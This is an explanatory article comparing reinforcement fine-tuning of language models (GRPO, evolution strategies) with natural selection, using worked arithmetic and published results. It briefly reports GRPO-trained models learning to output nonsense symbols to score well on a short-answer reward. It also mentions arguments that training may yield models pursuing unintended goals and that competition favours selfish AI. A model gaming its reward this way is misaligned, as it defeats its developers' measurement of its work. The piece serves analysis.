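# Single-Lineage Training and Population-Based Natural Selection

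## Training one model and evolving a population

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By this stage, the model can already continue almost any text because its developers have trained it on an enormous body of writing. They then give it tasks, score its outputs, and adjust it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce spread through a population over generations. Both processes involve variation, and the variants that do better have more influence on what comes next. Because of this similarity, people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often base arguments on evolution.

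Training a language model only partly resembles natural selection. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each next word. Fine-tuning is usually single-lineage training, meaning that it repeatedly revises one set of weights. Each version is a modified copy of the one before, and no competing set of weights is available to replace the current one. Natural selection acts on a population of separately inherited variants that exist at the same time, some of which leave more copies than others.

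### One step of fine-tuning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of reinforcement fine-tuning. A single step on one maths problem shows how it works.

The model answers the problem eight times. The answers differ because the model draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, and those probabilities are its policy. A checking program compares each answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight are right. The mean reward is then 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation:

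- each right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The two positive numbers and the six negative ones sum to zero. An answer's advantage therefore depends on the rest of its group. Had only one answer in eight been right, it would have earned +2.65; had seven been right, each would have earned only +0.38. (The formula for the spread divides by the size of the group, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, sets it out. Dividing by one less than the group size, the other common convention, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

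The training program then updates the weights. For each answer, it works out which small change to the weights would make that answer more likely and multiplies the change by the answer's advantage, so a negative advantage reverses the change. It adds up the results for all eight answers and moves the weights slightly in the combined direction. To keep the move small, the program caps the credit it gives for changing any word's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of itself. The updated model then produces a new batch of answers, and the program doesn't use the old eight again.

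All eight answers affect the same weights. If two of them would change a weight in opposite directions, the program adds the changes together. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* and updated the policy once after each round of sampling, but the program combines the changes the same way at any group size.

Developers have since changed some details. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, describes a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the division gives too much influence to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Without it, the advantages above would be +0.75 and −0.25. This version also discards any group whose answers all earned the same reward. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

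### One generation of selection

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 single-celled organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, half carry variant A of a gene and half carry variant B. Fitness in biology is the expected number of offspring. Here it is 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, and the parents die after reproducing. The next generation has 600 carriers of A and 500 of B, so variant A has risen from 50% to about 54.5% (600/1,100).

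Repeating the calculation puts A's share at 59% after two generations and 86% after ten. It passes 99% in the twenty-sixth generation, as A approaches fixation, the point at which one variant has replaced all others. Real differences can be much larger. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the example of evening primroses, in which pollen carrying one version of a gene had an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposes it, an advantage of that size cuts the weaker version's frequency to a tenth in about 2.3 generations.

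No organism improved during this process. The second-generation carriers of B have the same gene as their parents, but they make up a smaller share of the population. If the environment began to favour B, 45.5% of the population would still carry it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights directly, so the earlier version is lost unless somebody saved a copy.

### What varies and what is inherited

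Two worked sums do not settle whether fine-tuning is itself a form of natural selection. Biologists and philosophers usually approach that sort of question through three conditions that Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their traits.
- Differential reproduction: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that matter.

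Lewontin intended the conditions to be general, writing that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". The conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, so they do not require genes, and nothing in them rules out software. They do not require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria growing in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

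Lewontin's 1970 version of the conditions for natural selection requires fitness itself to be heritable, but the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that a heritable trait is enough. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, average height changes, even if height has no effect on reproductive success afterwards. Two of his other points matter for AI. Variation need not be random, so fine-tuning could still count as natural selection even though a training program calculates its changes. Culling without reproduction, as when a disease kills more of one type than another, is only part of natural selection.

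The sampled answers resemble a population in that they vary and some do better than others, but they lack heredity. Heredity, for Godfrey-Smith, requires parents and offspring to be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. Every answer in the next batch comes from weights that all eight earlier answers, including the six wrong ones, helped to adjust. No new answer descends from answer three rather than answer five, so none has a parent to resemble. A *kind* of answer, such as solving the problem by substitution, can become more common from batch to batch, and the arithmetic then looks much like the rise of variant A. But the kinds are tendencies within one set of weights, so an update that strengthens one can alter all the others, whereas variant A's success does not change variant B's genes.

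A model often has many running copies, which look more like a population. To train the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used 8 computing nodes to update the weights and 20 to generate answers, with each of the 20 running its own copy of the model. The updating program sends new weights to the copies as soon as it has them, even in the middle of an answer. Some copies may briefly lag behind others, but they are then only older versions of the same lineage, and a copy that happens to produce better answers does not have its weights passed on in preference to another's. A thousand copies of a finished chatbot talking to a thousand users also have no heritable differences for selection to act on, although their conversations differ. The frozen reference copy in GRPO is an earlier state of the same lineage, kept for comparison, and does not compete with the current model.

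Successive versions of a model's weights show nearly perfect heredity, since each version is the previous one plus a small change. But each version has exactly one successor, so none of them out-reproduces another. A single lineage can still improve a great deal. The Allen Institute first released its 32-billion-weight reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps. The model's score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 47.6 to 68.1 on a test of following precise instructions. Performance was still rising when the laboratory stopped the run because it had reached the limit of its computing budget.

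### How common single-lineage training is

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning in post-training "typically trains a single model" while researchers adjust the settings from one run to the next. According to the paper, post-training has made little use of population-based training, which runs several models in parallel and replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones. This mainly describes open practice, because companies with the strongest closed models publish much less about their methods.

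Cost is one reason. The Allen Institute found that reinforcement learning experiments took too long and were too expensive for it to test the full range of datasets and algorithms. The run for its smaller reasoning model, which has 7 billion weights, took about 15 days, although better software later cut that to six.

"One set of weights" is still a simplification, as the Olmo 3 recipe shows. Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned the model on worked examples several times, with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment). They compared the resulting checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) on a set of tests, tried out the best ones by hand, and blended two of them. They then trained the blend in several more runs, using pairs of better and worse answers, and chose again. This meets Lewontin's conditions because the checkpoints differ, the developers keep only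 some of them, and the chosen weights give rise to several new variants. It is a breeding programme, but one that lasts about two generations and shrinks to a single parent after each. The reinforcement learning that follows takes hundreds or thousands of steps along one line.

The laboratory also ran trial rounds of reinforcement learning to find out which data worked best. The researchers used the results to choose data for the final model, but they did not train any later model from the trial weights.

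Other developers train more than one model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs that never share weights, one for a model that answers directly and one for a model that reasons at length first. Each lineage produces a separate product, and neither can displace the other. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes averaging a small model's saved checkpoints between stages of training, which joins branches of a lineage that had only recently split.

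DeepSeek's more recent procedure is a bigger departure. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own GRPO run. It then used more than ten of these as teachers for one final model, the student, through a technique called distillation. The student generates its own text, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the teachers, giving the most weight to the specialist relevant to the task. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme with two teachers, one for tasks that need tools and long sequences of actions and one for alignment.

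So more than ten separately trained models do exist at once, and the student learns from each, but they don't compete with one another. The mathematics specialist and the coding specialist have different jobs, and neither can displace the other from the next generation, because the developers decide how much each teacher influences the student. "One set of weights" therefore describes most individual reinforcement learning runs more accurately than it describes the whole process that produces some recent models.

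AI products can also form a population, even if each model came from a single lineage. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) accepts that the AI industry as a whole meets Lewontin's conditions: GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differ from one another, newer versions descend from older ones, and unsuccessful ones disappear from the market.

### What a single lineage leaves out

Four dynamics of natural selection depend on having several variants alive at once.

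One is frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Variant A above had a fitness of 1.2 whether it was rare or common, so one of the two types must eventually disappear. If A's advantage shrank as A spread, both might persist. Lewontin thought that selection that depends on the make-up of the population was "common" and possibly "the rule".

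A population maintains diversity when several workable variants persist side by side, each carried by different organisms. A single model has to hold all its ways of answering in the same weights, and fine-tuning may narrow them to a few.

When lineages compete, a better one can replace one that fails. If there is only one lineage and it goes wrong, it has to recover by itself or its developers have to intervene.

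In speciation, a population splits into groups that can no longer usefully exchange genes. Each group can then adapt to its own way of life without interference from the other's genes.

Whether these absences matter for safety depends on what one wants to infer from evolution. Two arguments are especially common. The first is that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans who want many other things and use contraception, so training a model for one goal may produce a model that pursues a different one. The second, which Boudry attributes to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, is that competition among companies and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which tends to favour selfish systems.

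## When a population behaves like a single model under training

A population can contain several variants at once without showing any of the four dynamics that a single lineage lacks. Under some conditions, a population of thousands moves through the space of possible genomes as if it were a single point, on average in the direction gradient descent would take.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. Together, these numbers form the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest improvement. The program moves the weights a short way in that direction and repeats the calculation. (Textbooks usually describe reducing a measure of error, called the loss, which is the same procedure with the sign reversed.) GRPO updates a model's weights using a gradient.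 Surprisingly, mutation and selection can move a population in the same direction without calculating one.

### Why blind mutation follows the gradient

Suppose a genome is a list of d numbers, like a model's weights, and every possible genome has a fixed fitness score. A copy of the genome gets a small random change e, and this mutant competes with its parent. The mutant wins with probability 1/2 + k × (change in fitness), where k measures how strongly selection favours the fitter of the two. A neutral mutation therefore wins half the time, a helpful one more often and a harmful one less often.

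If the change is small enough, fitness near the parent is almost a straight slope. The change in fitness is then e · g, where g is the gradient and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Counting a failed mutation as a step of zero, the average step is the average of e × (1/2 + k(e · g)) over all the mutations that might have occurred. It has two parts:

- The 1/2 contributes nothing. If all directions are equally likely, every mutation has an equal and opposite one, and the two cancel.
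- The rest is the average of k × e × (e · g). If the mutations lie uniformly on a sphere of radius r, their squared length r² divides equally among the d directions, so the average squared change in any one number is r²/d. Changes in different numbers are uncorrelated. The average therefore comes to (k r²/d) × g.

The average step is the gradient multiplied by k r²/d, which acts as a learning rate.

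An example with two weights makes this concrete. Suppose that fitness rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, so that g is (3, 1). Let r be 0.1 and k be 1. Four mutations, one in each compass direction, give the same average as the full circle:

| Mutation | Change in fitness | Chance of replacing the parent |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, 0) | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −0.3 | 0.2 |
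| (0, +0.1) | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| (0, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.4 |

On average, the first weight moves by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.015 and the second by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.005. The average move is therefore 0.005 × (3, 1), and the factor 0.005 equals k r²/d = 0.01/2.

Single steps are much less orderly. A fifth of the mutations that lower the first weight survive, although they are the worst of the four kinds. The average step is about 0.016 long, while the typical random displacement is about 0.07. Over many mutations, the average steps add up while the random displacements partly cancel, so after 100 mutations on the same slope, the genome will have climbed about 1.6 units, give or take 0.7.

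### Genetic algorithms as noisy gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for neural networks in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure adds independent bell-curve noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight of a network. It keeps every change that lowers the loss, and it keeps a change that raises the loss with a probability that falls exponentially, at rate β, with the size of the rise. As the mutations become very small, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. This matches the formula above, with σ² in place of r²/d and β/2 in place of k.

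If the procedure never accepts a harmful change, the average step still points along the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ no matter how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues call this clipped gradient descent, though "normalized" is more accurate because the procedure divides the gradient by its own length.

The researchers checked the mathematics by training two small networks to reproduce a sine wave, one with 90 weights and the other with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers. Individual runs fluctuated around the path that gradient descent took. The average of 100 runs of the larger network was almost identical, weight for weight, to the network that gradient descent produced. The match is exact only for vanishingly small mutations. With larger mutations, the network can still learn but follows a different path, and with very large ones it doesn't learn in any practical amount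 of time.

Each run involved a single network and its latest mutant, and according to the paper, "a population of individuals is not required". The networks whose weights the researchers averaged never competed or exchanged anything. The proof doesn't cover populations whose members communicate, or methods that alter a network's structure.

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, added competition among offspring. One parent produces M mutants, and the best mutant replaces the parent unless the parent is better. For small mutations, this too is normalized gradient descent plus noise. Extra offspring lengthen the average step without changing its direction, but with sharply diminishing returns. By the paper's formula, progress per generation is about 2.9 times as fast with five offspring as with one, and about 6.3 times as fast with a hundred.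 A single offspring therefore gives the most progress per network tested.

Whitelam tested the case of five offspring on a network with 241 weights, again learning a sine wave. The average loss over 480 runs followed the prediction until the slope of the loss landscape became very gentle. The approximation then failed because, even over the length of one mutation, the landscape's curvature mattered as much as its slope.

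In the same paper, Whitelam argues that the slowdown relative to gradient descent depends on how many directions are strongly curved, and that neural networks have few of those. This addresses an old objection to comparisons with large models, which is that the formula k r²/d has the number of weights in the denominator and so suggests that random mutation should be hopeless with billions of them. On a landscape equally curved in all directions, a model with a billion weights would be slowed by a factor of several billion. With the patterns of curvature that other researchers have measured in neural networks, the formula gives a factor of roughly 25 to 2,000. Simulations on simple bowl-shaped landscapes matched the formula as the number of weights grew a hundred-thousandfold. Real networks have less regular landscapes, and Whitelam describes this part as a scaling argument rather than a proof.

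### A population that moves as one point

Both Whitelam results concern a parent and its immediate offspring. They also apply to a large population if it is genetically uniform nearly all the time. Biologists call this regime strong selection and weak mutation. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (2015) defines it as the regime in which the wait for a new mutation is much longer than the time a new genotype takes to replace its parent.

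Suppose one mutant appears in the earlier population of 1,000, with a fitness of 1.2 against 1.0 for everyone else. If bad luck doesn't eliminate it in the first few generations, its descendants make up more than 99% of the population after about 64 generations. If such a mutation takes hold once every 1,000 generations, the population is uniform more than 90% of the time, and its history is a single lineage, much like the successive versions of a model's weights. If one takes hold every ten generations, about six are spreading at any moment and no single genome can represent the population.

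In the uniform case, the derivation needs only small changes when "the mutant replaces its parent" becomes "the mutation reaches fixation". A mutation with no effect now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fixation, rather than a 1 in 2 chance of replacing its parent, but this constant cancels just as the 1/2 did. Under strong selection, harmful mutations almost never spread. They would be steps against the gradient, so the average step is longer without them. It still points along the gradient because mutations are equally likely in every direction.

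Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, connected this regime directly to machine learning. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of training examples at each step.) They started from the Gillespie-Orr model, a standard account of how organisms adapt through a series of mutations, and simplified it by assuming that each organism carries one copy of its genes, the population is large enough for selection to outweigh chance, and mutations are rare enough to arrive one at a time. Each new mutation then spreads or dies out depending on its own effect on fitness.

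Kucharavy and colleagues turned these assumptions into a class of algorithms that test random changes one at a time and keep the best. They proved that the chosen change approaches the SGD step as the number of candidates goes to infinity, if the landscape is smooth and the steps are tiny. In practice the number of candidates is finite, so the algorithm picks the best change it happened to try, which adds noise.

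### What the result assumes

The derivation and its extension to populations rest on six assumptions, and each fails somewhere in nature.

- Fitness is fixed. Every genome has one score, whatever else is alive. If fitness depends on rivals, the slope changes as the population does, and there may be no single hill to climb.
- The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers. DNA is a string of four letters, and it grows when a copying error duplicates a stretch. It has no gradient in the strict sense, though one can still compare the fitness of neighbouring sequences.
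- Mutations favour no direction. In the two-weight example, doubling the length of mutations to the second weight changes the average step from (0.015, 0.005) to (0.015, 0.02). The genome now moves mainly along the second weight, although the slope along the first is three times as steep.
- Mutations are tiny. A larger mutation can jump over a dip in fitness that would stop a series of small ones. Most real mutations are small relative to the whole genome, so the approximation is often reasonable.
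- Mutants arrive one at a time, or else organisms exchange genes freely. Without exchange, several useful mutants that arise together compete with each other and only one can take over. With complete mixing, each mutation can spread independently. The ones that reach fixation then add up to a step along the gradient, as long as their effects are small and don't depend on one another.
- No group stops exchanging genes with the rest. Once a barrier forms, the population has two genetic centres instead of one.

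Bias in the available variation has a counterpart in ordinary training. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that a population's variance acts on the gradient as a "preconditioner", a set of multipliers that speeds up movement in some directions and slows it in others. The more a trait varies, the more strongly it responds to selection. Adam, a widely used training method, also rescales the step for each weight separately. Uneven variation therefore changes the path a population takes without making the population fundamentally different from a single model.

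The assumptions about fixed fitness, separate mutants and free exchange matter more here because they rule out frequency-dependent selection, competition between lineages and speciation. Together they allow little lasting diversity. A population that meets them differs from a single model mainly in speed and noise.

### Whether this is an equivalence

The two processes match only in their average direction, so the word "equivalence" overstates their similarity. Their noise differs, for example. In SGD, noise comes from the choice of training examples. Suppose half the examples push two weights up and the other half push them down. The average gradient is zero for both weights, but a batch with more examples from the first half will raise both. SGD therefore always moves the two weights together, whereas random mutations would move them independently.

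A defender of the comparison can point out that evolution has correlated noise too. Wet years may favour two traits at once and dry years neither, and one mutation often affects several traits. But the simple derivation leaves these correlations out, so someone has to add them to the model.

Selection and gradient descent also differ in step size. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that the user chooses. In selection, the relation between slope and step length depends on how fitness translates into survival, and Whitelam and colleagues found two different relations by changing only the rule for accepting mutations. The difference is harmless for some purposes, since Adam and similar methods also alter step sizes and nobody treats them as a different kind of process. It matters for others, because altering step sizes affects how fast a network learns, which is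 why engineers adopted Adam, and can affect which solution the network reaches.

If mutations are tiny and favour no direction, the gradient is the only direction that the problem contains, so almost any procedure that prefers better to worse will follow it on average. This makes the appearance of the gradient a robust result, but a less informative one about natural selection than it first seems.

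The objection most relevant to populations is that a spread-out population can split. For example, a population might be centred on a mountain pass, with peaks to the east and west and lower ground to the north and south. Selection drives the members slightly to the east towards one peak and those slightly to the west towards the other. Their average position is still the pass, where no members remain. A single model trained by gradient descent would have gone one way or the other. High-dimensional landscapes contain many such points, so a spread-out population may divide repeatedly until it resembles a collection of separate training runs.

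Free exchange of genes can prevent the split by continually producing intermediates, and speciation is arguably rare enough to ignore when comparing evolution with training. But the derivation assumes that the population stays together, so it can't show that a real one would.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies look at first like an exception to single-lineage training. They train a language model by creating dozens or even a million variants of it and scoring them all, and researchers describe them in the vocabulary of populations, mutations and fitness. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

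1. Make 30 copies of the current model and add different random noise to all the weights of each.
2. Have each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most likely next word, so that any difference in score comes from the weights.
3. Standardize the 30 scores in the way that GRPO standardizes its rewards.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its standardized score, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the original model.

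GRPO varies the words and keeps the weights the same within a batch, whereas this method varies the weights.

In the two-weight example, the four mutations correspond to four copies whose scores differ from the original's by +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. Their standardized scores are about +1.34, −1.34, +0.45 and −0.45. Multiplying each copy's direction by its standardized score and averaging the results gives (0.67, 0.22), which is exactly along the gradient (3, 1). The worst copy contributes as much as the best one, because moving away from it is the same as moving towards its opposite.

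Like GRPO's sampled answers, the copies have no offspring. The program uses all 30 to adjust one central model, discards them, and makes the next 30 from the new centre, so there is only one lineage. Kucharavy and colleagues exclude methods of this type from their class of algorithms for a related reason. These methods combine the results of different tests instead of treating each mutation separately.

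The 30 copies do not have to exist at the same time. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues' software adds noise to a model, scores the result, and subtracts the same noise to recover the original. It stores only the random seeds, the short numbers from which it can regenerate the noise.

The method worked well in their main test, a puzzle called Countdown in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. It raised the score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. A much smaller Qwen model improved from 0.1% to 14.4% with the method and barely improved with GRPO. Other comparisons are closer. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks. With 100 rounds, the evolution strategy reached 75.1% on Countdown and GRPO reached 74.5%. GRPO was ahead on chemistry questions, 74.9%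 to 68.1%, until the evolution strategy had 300 rounds.

Scoring a cloud of variants could still have effects that training one model lacks. Qiu and colleagues argue that their method optimizes a "solution distribution" by improving the average score of the region around the central model. A trick that scores well only at one exact setting of the weights would fail for most of the perturbed copies, so the method should not favour it. In a test that rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output nonsense symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was small or absent. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not, even without a penalty. This evidence comes from one task and a few runs per setting, and it concerns the spread of variants around one centre rather than competition between lineages.

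*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proved that the update becomes the ordinary gradient if the noise per weight, which sets the cloud's width, shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. This threshold arises because noise of size σ in each of d weights puts a copy about σ√d from the centre. Below the threshold, the cloud contracts to a point and the update reflects only the slope. At the threshold, the update can also reflect how the landscape bends, and above it the update can grow without limit. The paper's experiments used populations of up to 1,048,576, with a technique that reduces the compute needed to run each variant. These variants also all fed into one centre, so the larger population gave a more accurate estimate of where to move it but added no lineages.

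In practice, the clouds are not obviously small. With the settings Hoy and colleagues used, each temporary copy lies about 95 units from the centre. GRPO moved the model only 1 unit while training it on Countdown. The evolution strategy moved it 87 units, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's, and reached nearly the same accuracy. Blending the two trained models in any proportion caused no sharp loss of accuracy.

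Their explanation is that the update has two parts. One resembles gradient descent and improves the score. The other is a random walk through the enormous number of directions that hardly affect the score, where the 30 samples of noise don't fully cancel. The expected squared distance of this walk is α²Td/N, where α is the step size, T the number of rounds, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With 100 rounds, 30 copies and 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of about 87, almost exactly what they measured.

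This process resembles genetic drift in biology, in which changes with no effect on fitness build up by chance. Chance has more influence in small populations than in large ones. Similarly, using four times as many copies here would halve the distance the centre drifts. But because there is only one centre, this drift does not split the lineage.

The wandering may do harm. After Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported more serious losses in smaller models and attributed them to the size and spread of the changes to the weights. *Understanding Evolution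 Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model may have overfitted its few examples rather than lost abilities broadly, because the finding came from a small training set, one training task and one held-out test.

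## Frequency-dependent selection and self-play

The derivation that turned natural selection into gradient descent assumed fixed fitness, which rules out frequency-dependent selection. Negative frequency-dependent selection favors a variant when it is rare, which can keep several variants in the population indefinitely. Positive frequency-dependent selection favors a variant when it is common, which tends to leave only one.

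### The hawk-dove game

The usual example of the negative form is the hawk-dove game, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in "The Logic of Animal Conflict". Two animals of the same species meet over a prize, such as a piece of territory. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt. Doves make a show of aggression but run away if the other animal attacks. Suppose that the prize is worth 2 and an injury costs 4:

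- A hawk that meets a hawk wins 2 half the time and loses 4 half the time, for an average of −1.
- A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, 2.
- A dove that meets a hawk gets 0.
- Two doves share the prize and get 1 each.

If hawks make up a share p of the population and animals meet at random, a hawk earns p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 2 on average, which is 2 − 3p. A dove earns (1 − p) × 1, or 1 − p.

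| Share of hawks | A hawk earns | A dove earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

These payoffs are added to a background number of offspring, so a negative payoff means fewer offspring than usual. Hawks do better than doves when they are rare, so they spread, but once they are common they mostly meet each other and their share falls. The two types do equally well at p = 1/2, and selection pushes the population back towards that point from either side. In general, the hawks' share settles at the prize divided by the cost, as long as the cost is larger than the prize.

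*Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* describes simulations of well-mixed populations with a prize of 6 and six different injury costs. The share of hawks evolved to the predicted value in nearly every case. For example, half the population were hawks when the cost was twice the prize. The exception was when the formula predicted more than 90% hawks, which left so few doves that chance eliminated them. Hawks lose on average when they meet only other hawks, so the population then died out.

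Selection in this game can lower average fitness. The average payoff is 1 − 2p², where p is the fraction of hawks, so it is highest when there are no hawks. As hawks rise from 10% to 50%, the average payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.5.

### Why a fixed reward behaves differently

Now suppose that a language model has two ways to answer a question, A and B, and a grader always gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.9. Once GRPO has subtracted the group's average, the credit for each answer seems to depend on frequency:

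| Share of A | Average reward | A's reward minus average | B's reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.09 |

A gets more credit per answer when it is rare, much as a hawk does. But in every row, A's credit is positive and B's is negative. In the hawk-dove game, the difference between the two payoffs is 1 − 2p, which changes sign at one half. Here A's credit always exceeds B's by 0.1, so the two answers don't balance at any share, and A keeps gaining until B has almost disappeared.

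A short calculation shows that the subtraction has no effect on direction. Let x be the share of A, let z be the number inside the model that sets its preference for A over B (technically the log-odds), and let b be whatever the program subtracts. Each time the model samples A, the update raises z in proportion to (1 − x)(1.0 − b). Each time it samples B, the update lowers z in proportion to x(0.9 − b). A turns up with probability x and B with probability 1 − x, so the average change is

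x(1 − x)(1.0 − b) − (1 − x)x(0.9 − b) = 0.1 × x(1 − x).

The b cancels. Subtracting an average reduces the noise in the update, but the update still favours A at every share.

GRPO differs slightly from this calculation because the group's average includes the answer's own reward, which cancels an eighth of that answer's credit in a group of eight. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, for a group of K answers, the expected step points in the same direction as it would with an independent baseline but is exactly (K − 1)/K times as long.

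Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect on speed. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models GRPO on a question whose answers are either right or wrong. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers, p, never rises, and it falls at a rate proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. The fall is about 127 times slower when 99% of answers are wrong than when half are.

An imperfect checker doesn't change this if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Right answers get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, whatever their shares. Right answers therefore still take over. A checker that passed wrong answers more often than right ones would reverse the outcome at every share. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards while training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy on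 separate test problems rose when the checker was better than chance and fell when it was worse.

With three or more answers, training does depend on frequency in one respect, but the group average isn't the cause. In the replicator equation, the standard mathematical model of selection, a variant's share changes at a rate equal to its current share times the difference between its fitness and the average fitness. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient training produces nearly the same formula, except that share × (reward − average reward) gives the change in the model's underlying preference for an answer rather than the change in the answer's share. The share enters the calculation again when the preferences become probabilities.

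The following example has a common right answer, a rare right answer, and a wrong answer. The last two columns give each share's rate of change.

| Answer | Share | Reward | Replicator equation | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common right answer | 0.6 | 1 | +0.12 | +0.043 |
| Rare right answer | 0.2 | 1 | +0.04 | −0.002 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.042 |

Under the replicator equation, the two right answers grow in proportion and stay in a ratio of three to one. Under gradient training, the rarer one loses a little ground even though it is correct. Rad and colleagues found the same tendency in their model of GRPO, where the initially most common correct answer eventually crowds out the others. This is positive frequency dependence, the opposite of the negative frequency dependence that maintains both hawks and doves in a population. It comes from the update rule,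 not the reward. The calculation treats each answer's preference as a separate number, whereas answers in a real model share weights.

Developers can also make the score itself depend on frequency. They can, for instance, reward unusual answers or, when choosing models to merge, split the credit for each example among the models that succeed on it. The cancellation above then fails, because one answer's reward affects another's. Gao and colleagues proved that when rewards are linked this way, subtracting the group average creates a zero-sum tournament, in which an answer gains by lowering the rewards of the rest of its group.

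### A mixture of types and a mixture in one policy

An even split between hawk and dove play can arise in two ways. Half the animals may be hawks and half doves, with each type breeding true, or all the animals may be identical and choose at random before each fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the second arrangement, a mixed strategy, as a player flipping a fair coin to decide whether to play hawk or dove. An observer who recorded only the fights might not be able to tell the two populations apart, because in both, half of all moves are hawk moves and the average payoff is 0.5.

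A mixed population of hawks and doves differs from a population of identical coin-flippers in what passes to the next generation. A successful hawk has hawk offspring. A coin-flipper that happened to play hawk and won has offspring that flip the same coin, so the win doesn't change how the next generation behaves. If a disease killed most of the hawks in the mixed population, the remaining hawks would do well and selection would restore the balance. The population of coin-flippers has no hawk type to lose, and selection has nothing to act on until a mutant with a biased coin appears.

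A language model that gives answer A half the time and answer B half the time resembles the coin-flipper, except that training adjusts the odds after every batch. It can therefore reach the same shares as a mixed population, and much faster. But the model doesn't store each behaviour separately. When a type falls from 50% of a population to 1%, its members remain as good at their way of life, because their genes don't depend on how many others carry them. A behaviour that a model uses only 1% of the time rarely appears in a batch, so it gets little training, and updates to other behaviours can alter it.

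This matters when each strategy takes a long time to learn, but hardly matters for a choice as simple as fighting or running away, because there is no skill to lose.

### Self-play with one set of weights

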